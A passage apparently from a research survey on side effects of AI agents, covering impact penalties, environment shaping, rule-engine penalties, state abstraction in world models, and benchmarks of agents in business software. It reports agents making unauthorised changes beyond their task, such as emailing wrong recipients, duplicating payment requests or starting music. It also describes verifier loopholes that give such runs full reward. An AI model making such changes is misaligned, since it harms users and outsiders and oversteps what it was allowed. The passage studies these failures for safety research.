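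$$\alpha_1\, r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\, V(s'),$$

where $r_1$ is its ordinary reward for that step. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much weight it gives to itself and to others.

Suppose both coefficients are 1 and there is no discounting. A villager's prospects are worth 100 with a clean well and 0 with a poisoned one, and nobody else is affected. If the agent gives the villager a probability $p$, hauling is worth $7 + 100p$ and dumping is worth 10, leaving out the terms that are the same for both. The agent hauls if $p$ is above 3%, so it dumps at 2%.

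A more cautious version replaces the average with the lowest value among the possible $V$. A tiny chance that the villager exists can then be enough to stop the dumping. But if the agent also allows for someone whose prospects are worth 0 whatever it does, the lowest value is 0 whether or not it dumps, and the villager's loss no longer makes a difference.

This approach, like the score for the oil-leaking truck, could protect the stranger at the far end of the valley, but both depend on the agent's model. If the agent's state is the same whether the well is clean or poisoned, every $V$ is the same too, so telling the agent that villagers exist doesn't help.

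### Changing the surroundings

People can sometimes reduce harm without correcting the agent's model. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein propose environment shaping, in which a person alters the surroundings so that the agent's usual behaviour does less harm. For example, someone can put a protective sheet on a rug that a robot pushes boxes over, or line a pit that leaks.

The agent shares examples of how it would do its task. The person estimates the harm and chooses the change with the greatest benefit, which is the reduction in harm minus the cost of the change. If each load of waste does 10 points of damage and lining the pit costs 40, lining it before ten loads prevents 100 points of damage, for a benefit of $100-40=60$. The agent then plans again, and the person undoes the change if it prevents the agent from doing its task or fails to reduce the harm.

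The agent's ignorance can even be useful here. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove that if a change affects only features the agent's plan doesn't depend on, the agent will act exactly as before. If a robot's model doesn't include a rug, someone can cover the rug without changing the robot's route.

In simulated box-pushing, the person saw at most five examples of the robot's behaviour before finding one of 24 possible modifications that prevented the side effects. In the 2022 experiments, an agent that learned from up to 500 pieces of feedback could not prevent them, partly because its model lacked the necessary features. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also surveyed people about such changes and received 180 valid responses about household robots and 180 about cars. About 74% were willing to put down a protective sheet for the robot, and 92.5% were willing to fit the car with a sensor that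 detects potholes and limits its speed. Of those willing to use the sheet, 64% would pay $10 for it.

The method requires someone who both knows about the harm and controls the surroundings. A homeowner can cover a rug, but a villager can't enter a pumping station to line its pit. Lasting changes to the surroundings can also hinder other agents or cause new side effects when the agent takes on a different task.

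### Penalties from a rule engine

Since 2025, much of the training of language-model agents has used rewards that a program can check, and some researchers have added similarly checkable penalties. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, keep the usual reward for completing the task and add a rule engine, a program that inspects each action just before it happens. The program penalises actions that break a rule, such as calling someone outside business hours or deleting files destructively, and gives credit for meeting requirements, such as checking a precondition before acting. It doesn't use the agent's world model, so the agent can't escape a penalty by failing to predict the damage.

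Li and Shi tested this on TerminalBench, where agents do tasks by typing commands into a real computer system. They trained a small language model five times with the penalty and five times without it. The penalty cut the average number of violations per episode from 3.71 to 0.66. Success rates were about 10% with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The penalised agent also took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with 4 for the unpenalised agent, so it didn't become safer by doing less. Because success rates were low, it's still unclear whether the penalty would reduce a more capable agent's performance more.

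When Li and Shi used a penalty without a task reward, success fell to zero in every run, because the agent could most reliably avoid breaking rules by doing nothing. A very large $\lambda$ causes the same failure.

Researchers turned to impact penalties because nobody can list every harm, and a rule engine brings that problem back. A rule against dumping waste in unlined pits would protect the well, but someone has to think of pits before writing it. The engine also checks only the action and the state before it, so it doesn't detect an unexpected result.

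### What the checkers leave unchecked

A check on the final state could catch harms that no rule about actions anticipates. Some benchmarks for software agents use verifiers, which inspect the stored data after a run and decide whether the agent did its task. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, examined two sets of them. He edited correct runs by hand, either leaving out part of the work or adding a change nobody had asked for. He confirmed the result separately, then checked whether the verifier passed it.

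None of the 261 runs edited to contain missing or incorrect work led to a confirmed false pass. The verifiers were less reliable at catching unrequested changes. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to ask several coworkers for their share of a dinner bill. The tests match each new payment request to a coworker but don't count the requests, so they also pass a run in which the agent asks the same person twice. Abrich repeated the last change in 48 tasks. The repetition altered the stored data in 15 of them, and the tests passed 6 of those 15.

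WorkArena, which has agents fill in forms on a business website, did worse. When its verifier ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which an extra field had been filled. A script on the page was supposed to record changes to other fields, but its record could disappear when the form loaded a new page. Checking after every entry caught many of these changes, but missed a change to a text or reference field if that field was filled last.

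Abrich designed the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so the results don't show how often agents exploit such gaps. But agents do send duplicates unprompted. In AppWorld's own baseline runs, 29 failed attempts made the same payment-request call twice. The verifiers also supply rewards for training, and three published training methods would give a run with a duplicate request the same maximum reward as a correct one, so training on those rewards would not teach agents to stop sending duplicates.

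Adding a count to the tests let them catch duplicates, as intended, but they still missed another change in the same app. In one of the earlier agent runs that Abrich used to check the repair, the agent had started playing music when its task was only to add songs to a queue, and both the original and the repaired tests passed that run. Like an agent's model, a verifier describes only some of the world, and the people who write it concentrate on what the task requires.

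### Noticing the harm and finding its cause

People need to know that something has gone wrong before they can write a rule against it or give feedback. Damage to what people know is harder to notice than a dirty rug. In the talk *Epistemic Side Effects* (McIlraith, 2023), the computer scientist Sheila McIlraith gave the example of someone who eats the last of a cake without telling the person who plans to have it after dinner. The second person falsely believes there is cake left and has no reason to complain until they open the fridge. McIlraith argued that such effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because nobody can inspect another person's beliefs.

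People also have to connect the harm with the agent that caused it. The learned-penalty method assumes that side effects appear immediately after the action that causes them, which makes this easy but excludes feedback that arrives years late. Even when feedback is prompt, it may be hard to tell how much each agent is responsible for if several contributed. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) considers warehouse robots that do no harm alone but block a corridor when several carry large shelves through it. A central monitor calculates the total penalty and divides it among the robots according to how much each could have reduced it by changing something under its control, such as the size of its load.

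The formula has the odd result of penalizing a robot that had no way to help. Suppose two robots cause a penalty of 10, the largest possible, and one could have prevented all of it while the other could have prevented none of it. The first gets a penalty of about 6.7 and the second about 3.3. A larger difficulty is that the monitor needs information about what causes the side effect before it can divide the blame. Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that designers have supplied this information or that the monitor has learned it from people.

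Perhaps nobody in the village has that knowledge. People who fall ill might suspect food, a virus or a nearby farm, and complain to a doctor instead of the pumping station. The agent then receives no feedback about the well, and some methods treat silence as approval. An agent that learns from corrections records a penalty of zero for any action its supervisor doesn't interrupt. A supervisor who watches the pumps but never tests the well would teach the agent that dumping is harmless.

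## What learned world models keep and what they discard

People need to supply only what an agent's own learning leaves out, and how much that is depends on whether training preserves features that don't help with the task. *Physical AI* gives the example of a logo on a cup. A model that predicts whether the cup will spill can ignore the logo, but a model that identifies chemicals may need it. Optimists about learned models expect capable systems to retain such features anyway, while people who think impact penalties will miss harms to these features expect training to drop them. Theory mostly supports the second view for models trained on a single task, but the evidence is more mixed for models trained to predict whatever they observe.

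### When a model may merge two states

The theory of state abstraction describes when a decision-maker can treat different states as one without making worse decisions. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted earlier proposals into five kinds. The strictest lets a model merge states $s_1$ and $s_2$ only if, for every action $a$ and every merged state $m$,

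$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s' \in m} P(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in m} P(s' \mid s_2,a).$$

The two states must give the same rewards and lead to the same merged states with the same probabilities. The other four kinds preserve progressively less. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, a short paper by the same three researchers (Walsh, Li and Littman), summarises what each kind guarantees. The table's last column is relevant to impact penalties because AUP has to compare an action with doing nothing even when neither is the best choice.

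| What merged states must share, for a given reward | Is the best plan in the merged model also best in the full one? | Does the merged model keep the value of every action? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions for every action | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every plan | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action if the agent then acts as well as possible | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | No |
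| The best action | Not always | No |

The fourth row means that a model can support perfect performance at a goal and still give the wrong penalty for that same goal.

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the last three kinds with an agent that moves around a grid. It can also change a colour or advance a counter, but doing either loses points and brings it no closer to its destination. The number of points lost by changing the colour depends on the current colour, so the rule that preserves the value of every action keeps the colour as well as the agent's position. The rule that preserves the best action and its value keeps only the position. All three rules drop the counter, even though the agent's own actions change it, because advancing it always loses the same number of points and its value never affects what the agent earns.

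Exact rules like these are of limited use where no two situations are exactly alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore studied models that merge states that are similar but not identical, and showed that the agent's behaviour can stay close to optimal. This is a good justification for coarse-graining, but "optimal" refers to the task's reward. A difference between two states that hardly affects the reward is among the first things such a model can discard, however much it matters to the people affected.

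### A river that costs nothing to forget

Suppose an agent runs a pumping station beside a river. The station's filters are either clean or clogged, and the river is either clean or polluted. The agent earns 1 point for every step that begins with clean filters. If it flushes the filters, they are clean at the next step, but the sludge pollutes the river permanently. If it waits, the filters clog and the river stays as it was. The river never affects the filters.

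This world has four states. For a given state of the filters, a clean river and a polluted one bring the same rewards and lead to the same filter states, so even the strictest rule lets the model merge them, which leaves two states. At $\gamma = 0.9$, flushing at every step is worth 10 starting from clean filters and 9 from clogged ones, and the two-state model gives exactly those values.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of forgetting into a training objective. They start from the Bellman update, a step that many planning methods repeat to estimate values. It takes a rough value function $v$ and replaces each state's value with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

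$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right].$$

Here the plan $\pi$ chooses the action $a$, and the model predicts the next state $s'$. Two models are value equivalent for a set of plans $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if they give the same update for every plan and function in those sets. Training minimises the total difference between updates in the real world and updates $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v$ in the learned model:

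$$\text{Loss} = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \left\| \mathcal{T}_\pi v - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \right\|.$$

Suppose a learned model tracks the filters correctly but predicts that the river always stays clean, and $\mathcal{V}$ contains only the task's value function, which is 10 for clean filters and 9 for clogged ones. For flushing when the filters are clean, the update is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$ in both the real world and the model. The other updates also agree, so the loss is zero, and further training on this objective will not correct the mistake about the river.

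A model that predicted the pollution would also have zero loss, because the true model is value equivalent to itself whatever functions the designers choose. Training therefore allows the model to leave out the river but doesn't force it to. The model is more likely to leave it out when its capacity is limited. Grimm and colleagues recommend value equivalence because agents can't represent everything. In their tests on small navigation, catching and pole-balancing tasks, agents that planned with value-equivalent models did better than agents whose models learned to predict every transition, especially when the models were small. They argue that the same principle underlies MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and video games. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), notes that conventional training may end up modelling irrelevant aspects of the environment, but an impact penalty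 needs some of those aspects.

### The penalty keeps what its goals already mention

Adding an auxiliary goal that depends on the river can make the model represent the river again. Suppose the designers add to $\mathcal{V}$ the value of keeping the river clean, which is 10 while the river is clean and 0 once it is polluted. Starting with clean filters and a clean river, the update for flushing is now $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$ in the real world. In the model where the river never changes, it is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. The model's update is 9 points too high, and the model has to predict the pollution to remove this error.

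This is circular as a defence of impact penalties. The penalty was supposed to protect things nobody had thought of, but a model trained this way has to keep the river only if somebody has chosen a goal that depends on it. Adding more goals doesn't necessarily help. Grimm and colleagues prove that a new function places no further constraint on the model if it is a weighted sum of functions already in the set. A hundred goals that depend only on the filters therefore constrain the model no more than two different ones. Random goals don't help either if the designers define them over the model's own states, because such a goal can't give different scores to two situations that the model has merged.

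This circularity can be avoided. If $\Pi$ covers every action and $\mathcal{V}$ contains enough functions to build every function of the state, only a perfect model has zero loss. In general, that takes about as many independent functions as there are states, or $2^{1000}$ for a world with 1,000 wells that can each be clean or poisoned. Keeping one well in the model takes only one function that depends on it, but someone has to think of that well in order to include the function.

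A more practical option is to define random goals over raw observations. Turner and colleagues did this in SafeLife by compressing images of the game into a single number. Such a goal can depend on something nobody named, as long as it appears in the images and the compression doesn't remove it.

### Models trained to ignore the background

Some researchers train models to forget on purpose. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, wanted driving agents to ignore clouds and architecture. They trained a network to turn each camera image into a short code $z$, so that the distance between two codes matched how differently the two situations would play out:

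$$\|z_i - z_j\|_1 \approx |r_i - r_j| + \gamma\, W(\hat P_i, \hat P_j).$$

The first term on the right is the difference in reward, and $W$ measures the distance between the predicted next situations. If two images have the same reward and lead to the same future, they should get the same code, however different they look.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated highway with 20 other vehicles. The agent received images from five cameras, earned reward for progress and lost some for collisions and steering. It drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent that learned directly from the images. The network also gave similar codes to scenes with an obstacle on the right, whether the obstacle was a dark wall, a bright car or a truck. This is a success for the driving task, as they present it, but a penalty computed from those codes would not reliably distinguish damage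 to a wall from damage to an occupied car.

They also prove that an ideal code of this kind keeps only the things that affect present or future reward. A code learned while training a simulated robot to walk also worked for standing and running, which depend on some of the same things. They point out that the code would not work for picking up objects, because it leaves the objects out. An auxiliary goal about those objects could not be defined in terms of this code.

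Researchers still try to make world models discard irrelevant information. *TaskSense* (2026) describes a method that filters out irrelevant parts of an image before they reach the model's internal state. But models don't always discard what they are meant to. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, ran Zhang and colleagues' code in a two-dimensional maze with irrelevant noise added to the agent's observations. When the reward depended only on horizontal position, the network became much less sensitive to vertical position, as the theory predicts. But when current noise helped predict future noise, the network retained much more of it, apparently because it was trained partly to predict what comes next. A river that stays polluted for years is also predictable, so a real network might keep information about it even if the reward doesn't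 require it.

Bastankhah and colleagues propose training an agent without a reward. The agent maximises its empowerment, which is roughly the number of different outcomes it can reliably bring about, so it has to represent whatever its actions can change. This looks well suited to side effects, since the agent's own actions cause them. The researchers prove that this representation can keep every feature relevant to control if the agent observes everything, those features change without randomness, and any two of their states can be reached from some common starting point in the same number of steps. The agent doesn't need to be able to undo its changes. In a maze, a simulated walking robot and a simulated kitchen, changing a relevant feature altered the representation at least about 1,000 times as much as changing a noise feature did.

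With this approach, the pump agent learns what it can affect by acting on it, so it would learn about the river by polluting it. Designers could confine the damage to a simulator, but the simulator would have to include the river.

### Models trained to predict everything they observe

Other models learn to predict the next frame of a video or the next word of a text, without any task reward, and they tend to retain more. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model that has to rebuild a whole image needs to keep the clouds, because the image is wrong without them. They consider this a weakness, and methods based on rebuilding images did much worse than theirs when natural video played behind a simulated robot. It is a strength for an impact penalty, because if the river is in the picture, a model that leaves it out makes errors that training can correct.

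The pressure to correct them may be tiny, because training usually minimises an average error. Suppose each frame has $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ pixels with a brightness between 0 and 1. Pollution darkens four of them by 0.5, and it appears in one frame out of 1,000. A model that never predicts the darkening adds

$$\frac{4}{4096} \times 0.5^2 \times \frac{1}{1000} \approx 0.00000024$$

to its average squared error. Getting every pixel wrong by just 0.01 adds 0.0001, which is about 400 times as much. A model with limited capacity therefore gains far more from improving the general brightness than from learning about the river. If no camera points at the river, the pollution adds nothing to the error. Text has the same limitation. A poisoning that nobody wrote about adds nothing to a language model's loss, although the model may have learned from other texts that waste pits can poison wells.

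Researchers often check what a model has retained with a probe. They freeze the model and fit a simple formula to predict a feature, such as an object's position, from its internal numbers. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two models that had learned to simulate Atari games. In Breakout, where the player uses a paddle to bounce a small ball against bricks, the probes predicted the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.99. For the ball's height, $R^2$ was only about 0.58, even though the player loses by missing the ball.

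Size can't be the whole explanation, because both models tracked the ball much better in Pong, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95. Zhang suggests that Pong is easier because it has fewer objects and no bricks. A model may track small objects in a simple scene but lose them in a crowded one, and most real places are crowded. Some features are hard to recover even in simple scenes. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), probes of three different methods all did poorly at recovering which way a block was facing.

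### Receiving a signal and having to predict it

Adding a sensor doesn't guarantee that a model will retain what the sensor measures. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built PokeWorld, a simulation in which a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. They trained models on 4,000 short episodes and varied which signals each model received and which it had to predict.

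Stiffness is detectable mainly through touch. A probe could not recover stiffness from a model that received touch signals but didn't have to predict them ($R^2$ = −0.01). The probe's $R^2$ was 0.43 for a model that received only images but had to predict touch, and 0.50 for one that both received and predicted touch. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern for force in recordings from real robots. A likely reason is that these models mainly predict their own internal summary of the next moment, so they don't have to predict signals that the summary leaves out.

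So if villagers persuade the station's owners to put a sensor in the well, the owners may also have to train the model to predict the sensor's readings. This brings back the circularity, since someone has to choose the prediction targets just as someone had to choose the auxiliary goals. It is milder here because a target can be a whole stream of raw data, and nobody has to say in advance which feature of the stream matters, just as no target in PokeWorld named stiffness.

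How far ahead a model has to predict also affects what it keeps. In one comparison of models that saw only images, the $R^2$ for an object's position was 0.05 when the model predicted only the next step and 0.90 when it also predicted 4 and 16 steps ahead.

A failed probe doesn't prove that a model has discarded the information. When an object was gliding freely, a linear probe recovered its drag much less accurately than the raw observations allowed. Yet the model's forecasts of how far the object would glide depended on drag almost exactly as physics predicts. The low probe scores for the ball in Breakout likewise may not mean that the information is missing, although a more flexible probe raised the score for the ball's height only to about 0.6.

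### Accurate predictions from the wrong laws

Even a model that predicts its data almost perfectly may not have learned the process behind the data. To test this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

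Vafa and colleagues then trained the transformer further to output the gravitational force on a planet. This should be easy for a model that has learned Newton's mechanics, because the force follows from the masses and the distance. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the transformer predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's, and in three the force didn't depend on distance. For a comparison model with access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

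A planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass hardly affects its path, so the orbits may not have contained the necessary information. Vafa and colleagues therefore repeated the test with pairs of bodies of similar mass and gave the model some of the answers for each system it had to complete. The result was another false law, with force proportional to $m_1/e^r$.

Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such models instead keep information about which next moves are legal. They trained five kinds of network on lists of moves, and about 90% or more of the networks' top predictions for the next move were legal. When they trained some of these networks further to reconstruct the board, the networks often placed pieces wrongly but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. On new tasks, all five kinds were more likely to treat two different boards alike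 if the boards allowed the same next moves.

In terms of state abstraction, the networks' task was to predict the next move, and they had partly merged boards whose differences didn't affect that prediction. A model trained on pumping-station logbooks could similarly merge a station whose pit leaks with one whose pit is sound, if the leak doesn't change the next logbook entry.

These networks are small by current standards, and each learned from only one kind of record. A language model may be trained on physics textbooks that state Newton's law, so the planet experiment doesn't show that today's general systems lack it. The test also requires researchers to specify the process they are looking for, so it can't identify what else a network has learned. But the test does undermine the inference that a network has learned the hidden causes because it predicts accurately. In Othello, the networks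 that did better on the test also did better at new tasks about the board, such as judging which player had more pieces. This fits the theorem that general agents contain world models, because the theorem relies on competence at many goals rather than accuracy at one.

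## Whether current AI agents foresee side effects they cannot see

Unlike the networks that learned orbits and Othello, the large language models behind today's agents have learned from text about wells, landfills and office software. If broad learning closes the gaps in a world model, the effect should appear in these models first. Business software is convenient for checking this because it logs the changes that follow an action, and researchers can compare the log with what the agent expected. The studies described here measured how well agents predict or notice the changes an impact penalty would have to count, and how often agents make changes nobody asked for. None of them tested an impact penalty.

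### A hidden rule about clearance levels

The most detailed test is in *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026). It uses a copy of ServiceNow, a platform on which companies manage support requests, equipment and staff accounts. The copy has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which are programs that run automatically when certain records change. An agent acts by calling tools that create, read, update or delete records. After each call, it normally sees only the tool's reply, such as a message that the update succeeded, and not what the workflows did next.

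In the main example, the agent has to assign two pieces of equipment to a user without giving anyone an item that requires a higher clearance than they hold. The user's clearance is just high enough for both items. The first assignment leaves the user with more than three items, so a workflow lowers their clearance by one level. This triggers a second workflow, which takes away any item the user is no longer cleared for. The agent gets a success message for each assignment and has no sign that anything is wrong.

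The agent can look up equipment and clearances but doesn't know the causal link between them, which is like the unknown flow between the pit and the well. The penalty would therefore be zero even with an auxiliary goal of keeping the user's clearance unchanged.

The benchmark has 234 tasks. In 50 of them, the agent carries out a job of about 13 steps under a stated constraint, for example that nobody may have more than three active incidents or that flagged articles must stay unpublished. In another 50, it has to find the violation in a finished series of actions. In the other 134, it has to predict changes from actions, or actions from changes. Gupta and colleagues ran the 50 jobs twice, once with ordinary tool replies and once with a log of the fields that changed after each action. The table gives the share of jobs that each model finished, and the share it finished without breaking a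 constraint.

| Model | Finished, tool replies only | Finished without a violation, tool replies only | Finished, with change logs | Finished without a violation, with change logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

Giving the agents the logs raised GPT-5.1's successes without a violation from one to seven and Sonnet 4.5's from two to fifteen, so missing information had been a large part of their problem. But even with the logs, Sonnet 4.5 failed 35 of the 50 jobs, and each of the other models failed at least 42.

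Some of those failures may have been unavoidable. An agent sees the log only after it acts, and a run fails if the agent breaks a constraint along the way, so it can't use the log to avoid a violation caused by a workflow it has never seen run. But the agents also overlooked information that was in the logs. One sample log lists 88 changes in four tables after a single action, and over a long job the agents lost track of which values were current. They sometimes believed they had finished a task that a workflow had since undone, and they generally didn't try to reverse a violation. A few jobs were impossible under the constraints, and none of the models identified them correctly, although the agents had instructions to report such cases.

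The study therefore mixes failures to foresee a side effect with failures to account for one that has already happened. When the agent saw only tool replies, it had no information that the first assignment would lower the user's clearance. It could still have looked up the clearance again before making the second assignment, and when it was given the log, it already had the new value. An impact penalty can't prevent the first kind of failure. It might help with the second, but only if the agent updates its model from the log before it computes the next penalty.

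Agents showed the same pattern when asked to find a violation afterwards. A correct answer had to name both the broken constraint and the action responsible. GPT-5.1 did this in 4% of cases from tool replies and 42% from logs. When Gupta and colleagues used only sequences with a single violation, four models scored between 70% and 80% with logs, compared with 10% to 20% without. Sequences with several violations were about twice as long, and the researchers suspect that the models lost track of the longer sequences.

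These figures may not reflect failure rates in ordinary office work. Experts studied the hidden rules and designed actions to trigger them. The agents were also instructed to follow the given steps in order, which limited their chances of finding a safer route. All eight researchers work at the company Skyfall AI, and the paper ends with a call for a new kind of agent that learns how its environment behaves. The models date from late 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

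### Predicting changes before they happen

An impact penalty needs to know the changes before the agent acts, so the prediction tasks are closer to what a penalty requires. Gupta and colleagues scored them by the overlap between the predicted changes and the actual ones:

$$\text{Overlap} = \frac{|\text{predicted} \cap \text{actual}|}{|\text{predicted} \cup \text{actual}|}.$$

A prediction counts only if it has the right table, field, old value and new value. On sequences of one to five actions, GPT-5.1 averaged 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22%.

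For the action with 88 logged changes, an agent that correctly predicted 20 of them and made no other predictions would score 20/88, or about 23%. A penalty of one point per changed field would then be 20 instead of 88. Making $\lambda$ about four times as high would roughly compensate for this, but only for actions with a similar shortfall. The models scored above 50% on actions that manage user accounts and poorly on those that manage the company's knowledge base, so a $\lambda$ that suited one group would be wrong for the other. The errors also differed between models, with GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 predicting far too few changes and Gemini 3 Pro predicting about the right number but often the wrong ones.

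Somewhat newer models did no better on this part of the benchmark. In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) reran it with two models released in February 2026. Over the same range of sequence lengths, Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 20% and Opus 4.6 about 24%, compared with 23% for Sonnet 4.5 in the same setup. They didn't rerun the 50 jobs, so we can't tell from these results whether newer agents break fewer constraints.

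They also offer an explanation that has little to do with how good the models are. Each company writes its own business rules and keeps changing them. What follows an action therefore depends on the current state $s$, the action $a$ and also the local configuration $c$:

$$s' \sim P(s' \mid s, a, c).$$

An agent cannot learn a particular company's rules from general reading. Similarly, as noted earlier, it may know that pits can leak without knowing that this particular pit does. This is a serious problem for the idea that a capable agent's model will contain what matters. In business software, however, the agent can often read $c$, because the platform stores its rules as records.

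### Looking up the rules

To test whether agents could use this, Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues built CascadeBench, a set of prediction tasks with invented tables and rules that no model could have memorised. Each action triggers three to seven rules. Some agents had to predict the changes without the rules, some received the relevant rules in advance, and some, which the researchers call discovery agents, could make up to 15 queries to the live system before answering.

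GPT-5 scored 10% without the rules, 32% when it could look them up and 42% when it received them in advance. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro followed almost the same pattern. The difference was largest for the changes most like side effects, those in tables other than the one the agent had acted on. On a more lenient score based only on which fields change, not on their values, the four models got between 0% and 4% of these changes right without the rules and between 62% and 65% with lookup.

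Training on examples helped little when the model faced a new company. The researchers trained Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, on recorded changes from simulated companies. With the rules supplied, it then scored about 92% on test cases resembling its training data. On CascadeBench, which uses a company outside that data, it scored 41% with the rules supplied, compared with 38% before the training.

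For an impact penalty, this means that whether a harm is foreseeable can depend on whether the agent checks for it. An agent that doesn't know the rules can't represent what will happen in the other tables. If it has permission to read the rules and doesn't, it has failed to check. If access controls hide them, it can only guess. Even knowing the rules isn't always enough, because some outcomes also depend on which of two programs finishes first.

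Even with a complete set of rules, the models missed most of the strict score. In two cases that Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues examined by hand, the models predicted 75% to 85% of the changes made by the first two rules in a chain, but only 4% to 11% of those made by rules that ran late. They also tended to assume that a rule would affect one record when it affected several. An inaction rollout predicts several steps ahead to catch delayed effects, so it would depend on predictions about the late part of the chain, where the models did worst.

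Most of the researchers work at ServiceNow, which makes the only platform they tested. That platform also suits agents that look things up, whereas the pump agent can't query the groundwater, and nobody has recorded where it flows.

### Learning the rules by experiment

An agent might instead work out the rules by changing things and watching what happens. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) tests this in another ServiceNow environment, with nine tables and 25 hidden rules. The agent edits records, looks for changes it didn't make itself, and writes down rules such as "when an approval is rejected, its sequence becomes 99". It then uses these notes to predict the effects of new actions.

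Averaged over three language models, these predictions overlapped 82% with the actual changes, compared with 74% for an agent that looked up the rules afresh for every question. The agent with notes could also read the rule definitions while it was experimenting, so the result doesn't show that experiments alone are enough. It recovered between 14 and 17 of the 20 rules that its notation could express. The researchers attributed its errors to rules it had never probed. Unprobed rules are a familiar problem for side effects, since an agent has little reason to try actions unrelated to its task.

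The researchers then changed one rule at a time without telling the agent. All three models updated their notes when a rule was changed or added, but none dropped a rule that had been removed. One model edited the relevant fields eight times, saw no effect each time and read the updated list of rules 35 times, yet kept the old rule at full confidence. Mishra and colleagues explain that a new value gives the agent something to account for, whereas detecting a removed rule requires noticing that an expected change is missing, and the agent's procedure had no step for that.

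The effect of this mistake on an impact penalty depends on what the old rule did. If the rule caused damage, the agent will keep avoiding an action that is now harmless. If the rule prevented damage, the mistake is dangerous. Suppose the pumping station once had a valve that closed automatically before waste could reach the well, but someone has removed it. An agent whose world model still includes the valve predicts clean water whether or not it dumps the waste, so it computes a penalty of zero.

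Mishra and colleagues could also restore their database before each run, but nobody can restore a village's well after an experiment.

### Agents with an accurate simulator

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing how agents act when they have a simulator that is always right and so don't have to learn anything. It tested nine models on four kinds of task, including steering a robot arm and playing Sokoban, a puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Before each move, the agent could try an action in a copy of the environment and see the result without affecting the real one.

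The agents differed widely in how often they used the copy. GPT-5 tried it in 21% of tasks, the smallest Qwen model in 7%, and one Llama model in nearly all of them. On a separate set of picture questions, where the simulator was a video generator, several models used it less than 1% of the time and GPT-5 never did. That simulator was less reliable, so ignoring it may have been reasonable.

The copy in the agent tasks was accurate, but having it hardly helped. GPT-5's average success rate rose from 47% to 48% and GPT-5-mini's from 41% to 43%. One small model stayed the same and the other six got worse, including the Llama model that had used the simulator almost every time, which fell from 35% to 27%. When the researchers forced agents to simulate before acting, performance dropped further. Agents often simulated and replanned repeatedly without making progress, or simulated only the action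 they already favoured, as if to confirm it.

These agents failed to foresee things they could easily have checked. This is less of a problem for an impact penalty, which compares acting with doing nothing. A program can run that comparison for every action, so the agent doesn't have to decide when to simulate or what the result means. If designers instead ask a language model to judge its own impact using a simulator, they can expect the problems that Qian and colleagues found. The models in this study are also old, and none are from the Claude or Gemini families.

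### Unrequested changes in plain view

In many cases, the harm requires no hidden rule. *Task Success Is Not Enough* introduced SABench, the set of email, calendar and ticketing tasks on which agents often made unauthorised changes while meeting the user's goal. At the start of each task, the agents received the full contents of the mailbox, calendar and ticket list. A program then compared every change they made with a list of the changes the user had authorised.

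Of all 2,211 runs, including those that did not meet the goal, 15.2% included an unauthorised change. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and 8.4% when it was clear. It also varied by model, from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. About half of the runs with unauthorised changes affected someone outside the workspace, for example by sending an email to the wrong recipient.

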